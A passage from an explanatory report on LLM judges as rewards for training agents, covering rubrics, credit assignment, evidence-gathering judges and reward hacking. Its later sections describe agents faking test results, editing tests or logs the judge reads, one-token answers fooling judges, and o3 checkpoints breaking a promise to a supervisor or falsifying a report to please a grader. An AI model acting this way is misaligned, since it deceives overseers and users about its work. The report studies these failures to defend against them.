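The paper's main reported gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 35.8% to 41.3%, comes from using anchors and voting together. Anchors alone account for 3.6 of the 5.5 points. The gains were less consistent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. In that setting, self-competitive ranking without voting scored 48.0% on MATH-500, below the 48.8% for verdict probabilities, although the paper describes its methods as consistently better.

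The improvement doesn't seem to come only from using more judgements. With 3B judges, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgements as RRC and averaged the results. It scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for anchors and 36.4% for self-competitive ranking. But RRC also compares each response with several opponents, while the probability method normally uses a single reference. The gain may come from the variety of opponents as much as from counting wins.

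More votes kept improving the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts. More anchors also helped at first, and 8 or 16 gave most of the gain. At 256 anchors the results levelled off or became slightly worse, perhaps because many anchors were nearly the same. With eight rollouts, 256 anchors would already require 2,048 comparisons per prompt.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation than comparing every pair of rollouts. But with eight rollouts, comparing each one with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28, so anchors save judgements only if there are three or fewer. The anchor-guided runs still took less time, and the researchers don't fully explain why. Generating the anchors took about an hour on 16 graphics processors (GPUs).

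Fixed anchors have the advantage of keeping the standard constant. If the current policy wrote the anchors, they would improve along with it, and the same response would earn less later in training. But if a policy improves until all its responses to a prompt beat all eight fixed anchors, every response earns the same reward, 0.8, and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. The trainers would then need harder anchors.

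In a test of self-competitive ranking, results were stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined above 1. The paper suggests that large values amplify noise. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor, so α should hardly matter on its own. A more likely explanation is that runs with a reasoning policy also add a separate reward of 1 for using the right output format, and a large α makes that reward count for less.

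All these tests covered chat, general knowledge and maths, where the judge compares final answers. For a coding agent, the judge might have to compare two long records of commands and test results. The closest evidence here for that case comes from travel planning.

### Other uses of a judgement

Trainers can also use a judge to choose which rollouts the policy should imitate. They keep the rollouts that score above some threshold and fine-tune the policy on them, a method known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* puts this method and GRPO into the same formula, where the main difference is the number that multiplies each token's gradient. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, that number is 1 for a rollout that passes and 0 for one that doesn't. In GRPO it can be negative, so the policy also learns from bad rollouts.

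If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, only the first passes a threshold of 0.8. If the judge mistakenly gives the last one 0.9, the policy imitates a bad patch, but the error doesn't push it away from the two acceptable patches that scored 0.6. Filtering limits the harm of a wrong score in this way, but the policy learns nothing from the rejected rollouts.

The model that generated the rollouts also matters. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3B model, filtering samples from the current policy worked about as well at first as filtering samples from the original model, but much better later in training. By then, samples from the original model no longer include the mistakes the current policy makes.

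Trainers can also turn judgements into preference pairs and train the policy on them with DPO. The rollouts with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 make a clear pair, and they can leave out the two that tie. A pairwise judge can supply such pairs without giving numeric scores. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the goal of maximising expected reward with one based on the pairs.

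In the RRC experiments, DPO reached 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.4% for anchor-guided ranking without voting. DPO used the same human preference data as the reward models, so this comparison doesn't test judge-made pairs.

The program can also give the agent the critique, which includes reasons that a numeric score leaves out, and let it try again. This changes the agent's next attempt but not its parameters, so the effect doesn't carry over to the next task. Trainers can make the effect last by fine-tuning the agent on the corrected attempt.

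Zhang, Chen and colleagues prepared their fine-tuning data in a related way. A language model, with some added rules, checked each rollout for effective tool use, correct content and a consistent final answer. They rewrote each failed rollout until it passed. If the judge's criticism is wrong, the rewritten rollout contains the judge's mistake, and fine-tuning trains the policy to copy it in full.

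### The cost of a judge in the training loop

A unit test runs on an ordinary processor, but a judge is a second large model that needs GPUs of its own or a share of the policy's. redai-infra's *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example*, part of the documentation for a training framework called Relax, shows how to divide eight GPUs between them. Its example trains a 4B policy on maths problems, with a 30B judge that checks each answer against a reference:

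| Layout | Producing and judging rollouts | Updating the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 4 GPUs for the policy, 4 for the judge | All 8 |
| Shared | All 8 hold both models, with 60% of memory for the policy and 30% for the judge | All 8 |
| Fully asynchronous | 3 for the policy, 1 for the judge | 2, with 2 more calculating token probabilities |

In the split and shared layouts, the program removes the judge from the GPUs after scoring, so that all eight can work on the update. The split layout suits a small judge, and the shared layout suits a large one that runs better across many GPUs. The asynchronous layout produces new rollouts while the parameters update. The documentation warns that this layout leaves the judge's GPU idle during training, and recommends the other two.

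Longer rollouts give the judge more to read. If a coding agent's rollouts are 50,000 tokens long, a judge that scores eight of them separately has to read 400,000 tokens. Comparing every pair raises that to 2.8 million, and comparing each rollout with eight anchors of the same length raises it to 6.4 million. Repeated votes on the same pair can reuse the computation from reading it if the order stays the same, but the judge still has to write each new critique.

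Settings that make a judge use less compute or give steadier outputs can conflict with the methods that make it accurate. redai-infra recommends a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the judge give nearly the same output every time. That suits a single judgement, but voting only helps if the judgements vary. The example also gives a reward only when the judge's reply is exactly "1". A reply of "1." or "Yes" gives the policy no reward, so correct answers could be scored as failures because of how the judge formats its reply.

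To keep the judge's input short, the example passes it only the text after "Answer:", or the last 300 characters if that label is missing. This is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer, but a judge scoring a coding agent this way would see the end of the closing message and none of the patch.

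## Scoring agents that act over many steps

Even if a judge reads the whole rollout, a single score doesn't show which of the agent's steps were good and which were bad.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the coding agent makes twenty tool calls on the export bug. In the first three, it finds the export function and reproduces the crash. At the fourth, it misreads the error message and decides the bug is in the spreadsheet library. It spends the other sixteen calls writing a careful workaround for the library and testing that workaround only on orders with an address. The export still crashes when the address is missing.

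An outcome reward depends only on the result, so this rollout gets 0. A process reward scores individual steps, so it could give the first three steps high scores and step four a low one. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the result.

Suppose an agent takes three good steps, makes a mistake at step four, works carefully through steps five to twenty, and fails the task. If three of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives every token an advantage of +1.29 in the successful ones and −0.77 in the failed ones, so training on this rollout discourages the three good steps as much as the mistake. The other rollouts partly correct this. If all eight begin with the same three steps, the effects on those steps roughly cancel, because 3 × 1.29 is about 5 × 0.77. But the mistake and the careful work after it appear only in failed rollouts, so training makes both less likely.

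A more exact way to define a step's credit is the change it makes to the policy's chance of success:

credit of step t = V(t) − V(t − 1)

Here V(t) is the probability that the policy will succeed if it carries on from the end of step t. With invented probabilities, the rollout might look like this:

| Steps | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40% | |
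| 1–3 | Finds the function and reproduces the crash | 45% | +0.05 |
| 4 | Blames the spreadsheet library | 5% | −0.40 |
| 5–20 | Writes and tests the workaround | 0% | −0.05 |

The credits add up to the final result minus the starting chance of success, here 0 − 0.40. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets no credit, even if it involves a lot of activity. V is hard to measure. Running the agent eight more times from the end of each step would take 160 extra runs for this one rollout. A judge can give an estimate with less compute, because it can read the rollout once and identify step four as the mistake. The mistake is also much easier to see in hindsight, after the export has crashed again.

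### Text that the agent didn't write

The training program handles a rollout as one long sequence of tokens, which includes both the policy's own text and the results that tools return. If the program treated all these tokens alike, it would update the policy as though the policy had written the tool results itself. After a successful rollout, the policy would become more likely to write lines such as "225 tests passed" without running any tests.

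Trainers prevent this by masking the gradient, which means multiplying each token's term by 0 or 1:

update = sum over tokens of m × A × ∇log π(token)

The mask m is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for tokens a tool returned, and A is the advantage. This matches the policy gradient in the previous section, where the terms for tools' results drop out. The results stay in the policy's input, so it still learns how to respond to them. If the agent wrote 1,000 of a rollout's 10,000 tokens, only those 1,000 contribute terms to the update. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) masks tool output so that the agent learns to plan, choose tools, write their arguments and decide when to stop, rather than to imitate the tools.

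### Choosing steps with a rubric

A rollout can pass every test even though the agent opened files that don't exist and repeated commands that had already failed. Another rollout can include a good script for reproducing the bug and still get 0 because of a small error at the end. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, tried to correct both problems by having a judge choose the agent's steps while it worked. The team, from ETH Zurich and ByteDance, built its training rollouts as follows:

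1. The agent proposes three or five possible next actions.
2. A judge gives each action 0 to 4 points on each of four equally weighted criteria.
3. The program carries out the action with the highest total and discards the others.
4. When the rollout ends, the program runs the tests and keeps the rollout only if they pass.

The rubric's criteria are whether an action follows a recommended workflow, yields useful information, makes strategic progress, and avoids errors and repetition. The workflow includes running the existing tests, reproducing the bug before editing anything, and testing again afterwards. The rubric can't make up for a rollout failing the tests, but it changes which steps the successful rollouts contain.

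In another version, the agent produces three continuations of five or seven steps each, and the judge compares them in pairs. The judge can then see what each command returned, whereas a judge of single actions has to choose before the program runs them. Longer continuations also differ more from one another, which makes them easier to rank, but the judge can choose one that contains a bad step if the steps around it are good.

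Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 36B agent on 500 rollouts from each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. For the baseline, they used rollouts that had passed the tests without any help from a judge:

| Rollouts used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved | Rollouts with an avoidable error | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | | |
| Passed the tests | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
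| Judge chose among 3 actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Judge chose among 5 actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Judge chose among 3 seven-step stretches | 40.2% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Judge chose among 3 five-step stretches | 40.5% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

All four versions did better than the baseline, although a difference of 3 or 4 points on 500 tasks could be due to chance. The agent's habits changed less than might be expected from the rubric. After training with five candidate actions, it ran tests in 87.8% of rollouts, compared with 81.7% for the baseline. The rubric strongly favoured reproduction scripts, but the share of rollouts with one rose only from 6.6% to 9.8%.

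The judge also saw the correct patch, which makes these gains harder to interpret. It could prefer an action that opened the right file because the patch showed where the fix belonged, even if nothing the agent had read so far pointed to that file. Fine-tuning would then train the agent to imitate a lucky guess. The method also works only on bugs that someone has already fixed.

In another experiment, the agent solved 48.0% of these tasks and the judge solved 43%. Training on rollouts chosen with the judge's help raised the agent's score to 50.6%, while training on rollouts that had only passed the tests lowered it to 46.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't have to be an expert at the task to guide an agent. That is plausible for a judge that can see the correct patch, but the evidence is weak, because the 2.6-point gain isn't much larger than the 1.2-point drop, which they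 attribute to normal fluctuation.

### A score and a critique

Agent-RRM, the judge in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, evaluates a finished rollout without a reference answer. It writes a reasoning trace that analyses the rollout, a short critique of its faults, and a score from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on rollouts from several models, using judgements by the larger GPT-OSS-120B as examples. The judge and the agent started from the same 8B model. The agent had six tools, including web search and a Python interpreter.

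The researchers compared three ways of using the judge:

- **Critique only.** The agent reads the critique and tries again, with no change to its parameters.
- **Score only.** The reward is the correctness of the final answer plus 0.3 times the judge's score.
- **Both.** During training, the agent makes a first attempt and then a second one after reading the critique. GRPO compares all these attempts with one another, using the same combined reward. After training, the agent works without critiques.

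They tested the agents on 12 benchmarks. The table shows five of them: general assistant tasks (GAIA), finding information on websites (WebWalkerQA), web research (xbench), factual questions that need several steps (Bamboogle) and competition maths (AIME 2024).

| Agent | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
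| Original model with critiques | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15.0% | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Trained with the score added | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% | 72.8% | 53.3% |
| Trained with score and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% |

Adding the score raised the average across all 12 benchmarks by 3.6 points over training on correct answers alone, and adding both the score and the critiques raised it by 5.9. The paper claims that adding the score helped on every benchmark, but the result on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, fell from 94.5% to 94.1%. Some of the benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The combined method also trains on twice as many attempts per question, which may explain part of its advantage.

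The judge can point to a particular step in its critique, but it scores the whole rollout, and GRPO still spreads that score evenly over all twenty calls. The critique helps with credit assignment by guiding a second attempt. If the judge notes that the agent blamed the wrong component at step four, the agent can try again without that mistake, and training can compare the two attempts.

The weight of 0.3 keeps the judge's score from outweighing the answer check. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer with a perfect score from the judge gets 0.3, well below any correct answer. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in the judge's scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the 0.3, so the judge's scores have the same effect as they would with a weight of 1. In the researchers' tests on AIME 2024 and xbench, weights between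 0.2 and 0.4 worked best, and performance declined slightly at 0.5.

### Agents with large sets of tools

An office assistant may have access to hundreds of tools, and it can fail by choosing the wrong one or by giving the right one the wrong date. Gupta and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, trained small agents to work with many tools and used task-specific rubrics to score them. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each task from its description and the available tools, without seeing any rollouts. Each criterion belonged to one of four categories:

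| Category | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | Whether the agent did what the user asked |
| Tool appropriateness | Whether it chose relevant and necessary tools |
| Tool grounding | Whether it used the tools' results faithfully |
| Parameter accuracy | Whether it gave the tools the right arguments |

The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. A program averages the scores within each category, then combines the four averages, giving task fulfilment the most weight. The judge therefore has to assess different kinds of mistake separately, but the policy still receives one reward for the whole rollout.

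The researchers trained agents on 304 tasks and tested them on 104 others, with o4-mini scoring task fulfilment out of 10:

| Reward used in training | 4B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o without rubrics | 3.25 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-30B without rubrics | 3.12 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o with rubrics | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-30B with rubrics | 3.87 | 3.18 |

Rubrics raised the score in all four comparisons that kept the judge the same. The gain was large only for the 4B agent with Qwen3-30B as the judge, at 0.75, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 in the other three. The 4B agent also did better with rubric scores from Qwen3-30B than with those from GPT-4o, so a good rubric may let trainers use a cheaper judge.

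For comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, scored 4.38. The paper reports 4.15 for a 4B agent that calls its tools by writing code, and it attributes part of that result to rubric rewards. But it states elsewhere that the researchers had not yet applied rubrics to agents of this kind, so 3.87 is the safer figure for what rubrics achieved.

All these scores come from a language model that reads the record of the agent's work and assesses the same four categories as the training reward. An agent could gain points by learning to make its records look better in those categories, without doing more of what users asked.

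### What a judge can know from the record

Suppose the coding agent's closing message reports that all the tests pass, but it never ran them. A judge that reads only the message can't know this. A judge that reads the full record can look for the command that ran the tests, and rerunning them provides different evidence again:

| What the agent did | What the full record shows | What rerunning the tests shows |
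|---|---|---|
| Ran no tests | No test command | Whether the code passes now |
| Ran a script that only prints "all tests passed" | The deception, if the record includes the script's contents | Whether the code passes now |
| Ran the tests, then edited the code again | That the result is out of date | Whether the later edit broke anything |

A grader has to check the record to see whether the agent ran the tests and check the code separately to see whether it passes, because an agent can run tests that fail or write passing code without testing it.

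The record of the agent's actions has to come from the program that runs the tools, and it has to mark which text each tool returned. Otherwise, the agent could write a fake test result in its own message. The record must also be complete, because if it was shortened to fit the judge's input, a command missing from it may still have been run. Even with a complete record, a judge may not notice that one command is missing among 50,000 tokens.

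An experiment with written answers suggests how false claims can arise when a judge only reads. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 7B policy with Rubric-ARM, a judge that compares answers by reading them. They then tested the policy on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. After training, 56 of the policy's 541 answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before.

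Meanwhile, the policy became worse at following instructions, and its average accuracy on IFEval fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat answers, rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but most of the gain came from style, and the score rose by only 2.5 points after an adjustment for it.

A reading judge doesn't always have this effect. After training with another one, Rubric-RM, the policy made only one such claim and its accuracy on IFEval improved. Agents could learn in the same way to claim that they had run tests, but this experiment involved no tools or test runs.

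### Judges that gather evidence

Liu and Wang also built ReVeR, a judge that can run Python before it gives a verdict. It first writes criteria from the instruction, without seeing any answers. The criteria are either hard rules, which an answer meets or doesn't, or principles, which an answer can meet to varying degrees. The judge writes a program for anything it can count and assesses the rest by reading. An answer that meets more hard rules always gets a higher reward, and principles only rank answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

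One instruction asked for the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and another had 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and chose the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written almost the same rule but chose the wrong answer all six times. With the answers in one order, it wrote that only the answer with 13 met the requirement.

GRPO training with two versions of ReVeR raised a policy's average score on tests of instruction following and chat from 53.9% to 56.6% and 57.4%. Training with Rubric-RM raised it to 55.1%, and training with Rubric-ARM lowered it to 51.8%. The policies trained with ReVeR each made at most two explicit claims to have followed the instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running programs, because ReVeR also writes its criteria differently and scores answers one at a time. But a program that counts words returns the same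 number whatever the policy claims about its answer's length. For the export bug, the judge could run the tests itself and open the exported spreadsheet.

Checking other claims requires a search instead of a calculation. OpenRM, the judge in *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), can search Wikipedia and a collection of research papers before choosing between two long answers. The researchers trained it on 27,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, a language model wrote the better answer with a source document and the worse one without it.

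On new pairs made in the same way, OpenRM chose correctly 91.3% of the time. GPT-4o with search tools reached 62.8%, and a judge trained on the same pairs as OpenRM but without search reached 68.0%. Some of OpenRM's lead may come from learning to recognize answers written with a source. On two established benchmarks, it averaged 78.5%, almost the same as a 7B reasoning judge that doesn't search (78.1%).

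In one of the paper's examples, OpenRM searches for foreign influences on Romanian culture and finds text about Slavic influences that fits one answer, but it prefers that answer mainly because the answer is more detailed. So a record showing that the model searched doesn't prove that the evidence it found decided the verdict.

### Tasks with no single correct result

A shopping agent may find two suitcases that meet the user's budget and size limit. Which is better depends on the user, so neither a test nor a search can establish it. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for such choices on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, using shoppers' behaviour as the standard.

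The data cover more than 120 types of shopping behaviour over a month, such as searches and product comparisons. Pairs of better and worse responses were built by working backwards from each purchase. At the final step, the better response recommends the product the user bought, and the worse one recommends a similar product the user considered. For earlier steps, a language model wrote a response that fitted what the user did next, then made a copy worse in one respect, for example by ignoring a preference the user had shown. The judge is given only what happened before the decision. It uses this to write weighted criteria for that shopper, then scores both responses on each criterion and cites its evidence.

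The benchmark contains 373 decisions, and a judge must choose correctly with the responses in both orders. The best prompted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right on 80.4%. These are the results for the 27B version of E-GenRM:

| Version of E-GenRM | Accuracy | Judgements that used a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| No lookups | 82.6% | 0% |
| Can look up product facts and reviews | 86.3% | 95.8% |
| The same, after training on when to look | 87.4% | 22.1% |

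Training for the last version added a point when the judge needed a lookup, made one and chose correctly. It subtracted a point when the judge made an unnecessary lookup or skipped a necessary one. Most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the information, and the training mainly removed unnecessary lookups.

A purchase is an imperfect standard for the judge to use, because the user may later return the product or may never have seen a better one. Still, a preference the user has shown repeatedly is better evidence of what suits them than a general idea of a good suitcase.

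Sun and colleagues then used the judge to train Taobao's shopping agent. Alibaba's own evaluation model scored the agent 0.653 before this training, 0.715 after GRPO with a prompted Gemini judge and 0.728 after GRPO with E-GenRM, so using a general model as the judge was enough to get most of the gain. In a 14-day trial with real users, the satisfaction rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The researchers don't describe the control agent, so we can't tell how much of this rise came from their judge and how much from further training.

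### Rewarding the appearance of diligence

An agent can learn to take steps that look diligent but aren't useful. The rubric from Huang and colleagues gives points for writing a reproduction script, and an agent could earn some of those points with a script that reproduces nothing. The same could happen with points for choosing suitable tools or citing evidence.

One response is to combine step scores with a check of the environment's final state, meaning the files, database records or orders that exist after the agent stops. For the export bug, a program could export an order that has no address and check that the order's other details appear in the spreadsheet. The agent can't pass that check by adding steps to its record.

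How trainers combine the two matters. In the example below, passing the final check earns 1, and the judge's score for the steps counts for up to 0.3:

| Rollout | Final check | Step score | Reward if the scores are added | Reward if steps count only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but untidy | Pass | 0.4 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Wrong but busy | Fail | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Wrong and brief | Fail | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |

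The correct rollout scores highest whether step scores are added to the outcome score or counted only after a pass. But if a hard bug produces only failed rollouts, adding the scores teaches the agent to take more steps without fixing the bug. Counting steps only after a pass avoids this, but it also gives no credit to a failed rollout that was good until step four, and giving that credit was one of the main reasons for scoring steps.

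The clearest evidence for making step rewards depend on the outcome comes from training judge models. Hu and colleagues rewarded OpenRM, a judge that uses search tools, for choosing the right tool only when its final verdict was also correct. Without that condition, it searched too much, apparently because it could earn reward for searching even when its verdict was wrong. When they rewarded only the verdict, it stopped searching and guessed, so the step reward was useful too.

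Sun and colleagues found something similar with their 9B judge, which they rewarded for correct choices and for factual claims that the evidence supported. This stage of training raised the judge's accuracy from 68.6% to 73.2%. From the same starting point, rewarding only supported claims lowered accuracy to 54.2%, while rewarding only correct choices raised it to 70.2%.

In both experiments the outcome was a correct verdict, not a change in an environment. The study by Huang and colleagues is closer to the reply, because it kept only rollouts that passed the tests. It shows that choosing steps with a judge can improve on the tests alone, but it didn't include a judge without the tests. Agent-RRM's experiments also compare the answer check alone with the combined reward, but not with the judge's score alone. A direct test would train the same coding agent with step scores alone, with a final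 check alone and with both, then have people inspect the results.

A check of the final result can also miss faults, such as the loss of the order's data when the patch writes an empty row. A judge that reads the agent's steps could detect the decision to discard that data.

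## How agents learn to exploit a judge

If a judge overrates something the agent can produce at will, the agent will tend to learn to produce more of it during training, even though nobody has told the agent about the fault.

### Hacks, noise and bad rubrics

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that doesn't serve the purpose for which the trainers set up the reward. An agent that stops the export crash by writing an empty row, and gets a 1 from the tests, has hacked the tests. Over-optimisation happens over a whole training run, when the trainers carry on past the point where a higher score still means better work. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe both with a quantity they call the proxy gap:

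Δ = r* − r̃

Here r* is what a piece of work is worth to the developers, and r̃ is the reward it gets. If the empty-row patch is worth 0.1 and gets a reward of 1, the gap r* − r̃ is −0.9. Hacking occurs when training makes such outputs more likely, so that r̃ rises while r* falls.

Random errors by the judge also leave a gap between reward and actual success, but the policy can't learn to exploit them. Suppose the agent fixes a bug 30% of the time, and the judge also accepts a random 10% of the failed patches. The average reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the agent can raise it only by fixing the bug more often. Now suppose the judge accepts 60% of failed patches that come with a confident closing message, and still accepts 10% of the others. An agent that learns to always write such messages gets an average reward of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 without fixing the bug any more often. To reach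 0.72 without the messages, it would have to fix the bug 69% of the time, which is much harder to learn than writing confidently.

A badly written rubric causes a different problem. If the rubric gives points for a comment on every changed line, and the agent writes a useful comment on each, the code may become tiresome to read. But the agent did what the trainers asked and the judge scored it correctly, so a better judge would give the same score, and the trainers have to change the rubric instead. By contrast, the empty-row patch is a hack even when it earns full marks on a rubric that doesn't mention the order's data, because nobody asked for an empty row.

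### When score and quality part ways

During a training run, the judge's score usually keeps rising. An independent measure of quality, such as ratings from outside reviewers, rises with it at first, then levels off and falls. At the start, the easiest way to score higher is often to do better work. Later, training pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data. Superficial signs of quality dominate the score on such outputs, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues.

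The classic measurements date from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its verdicts became the training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores that the large one gave. Those scores followed one curve when they picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

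Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which trainers often use against hacking, did not improve the large model's score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

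Those reward models were scalar. Liu and Wang's Rubric-ARM experiment, described in the previous section, suggests that a generative judge can produce the same split, since their policy improved on a chat test while getting worse at following instructions. But the policy was measured only at the start and end of training, so the results can't show when quality peaked.

A trainer who watches only the judge's score can't tell when the agent's actual performance peaks, because the score keeps rising. To find the peak, the trainer needs a second measure that isn't part of the reward, such as a test by a program that opens the spreadsheet or a developer's review of a sample of patches every few hundred updates.

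### Answers that judges wrongly accept

Some judges accept answers that contain no solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference. Judges built on well-known models often marked an answer correct when it was only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers had noticed this in a training run where the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings of this kind, which the judge kept rewarding.

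Training a judge carefully reduces false acceptances but doesn't eliminate them. The rubric judge that Yu and colleagues trained still gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of responses with no final answer. If all eight rollouts on a task lack an answer, and the judge accepts each with a probability of 11.5%, independently of the others, it will accept at least one 62% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, training reinforces that rollout as strongly as it would a single real success. False acceptances therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, where there are few real successes to reinforce instead.

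Wang, Tian and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what the agent exploits. Applied to the export bug, they might look like this:

| What the agent exploits | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that go with high scores | A long, well-organised closing message for a patch that doesn't work |
| Different work that gets the same score | A guess at the cause, with an invented line of reasoning to support it |
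| The judge's blind spots | A message that leaves out the one change the judge would mark down |
| The environment | An edit to the tests or to the log that the judge reads |

An agent that can edit the log can defeat even an excellent judge. Hacks also occur outside the laboratory. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, has found some while training on its users' sessions.

### Does the agent aim at the grader?

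A hack does not show that the agent knows it is being scored. The agent may skip difficult tests out of a habit that training reinforced, or it may work out what the grader checks and do that. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, call the second tendency reward-seeking. Their post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other, since a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour is what earns reward.

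*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of reward-seeking. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and returns 4.

Such open reasoning is an unreliable guide, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter either. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

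1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code. It writes a matching set in which another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on all these documents, about 20 million tokens. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
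3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no documents in the prompt.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy writes code in the given way.

Suppose f is the use of list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the alternative is an ordinary loop. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents include the users' preference because, in early trials that gave only the grader's, a model could conclude that users must want the same thing and follow it for their sake. The researchers also kept the beliefs out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' style.

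The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints without safety training from the reinforcement learning run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies to cover every pair of parties and three matters of style, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over these, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main test sets and mixed on the other two.

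The best-known result replaces style with honesty. In this test, the agent must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the coding task without it. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

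| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint in the last row already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. Believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate to 9%. This is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the agent is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

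The researchers also checked the method against known answers by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three test sets, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version. They may be right, but a measure biased towards the grader would produce the same result.

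The study didn't measure the o3 that OpenAI released, and it tested checkpoints from only one training run. Most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on invented documents could have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that the fine-tuning didn't work. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The main limit for this report is that the documents described a grader for code with checkable results. A model that learns to reason about such a grader could presumably also reason about a judge that reads its closing message, but the study didn't test that.

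### From hacking to other misconduct

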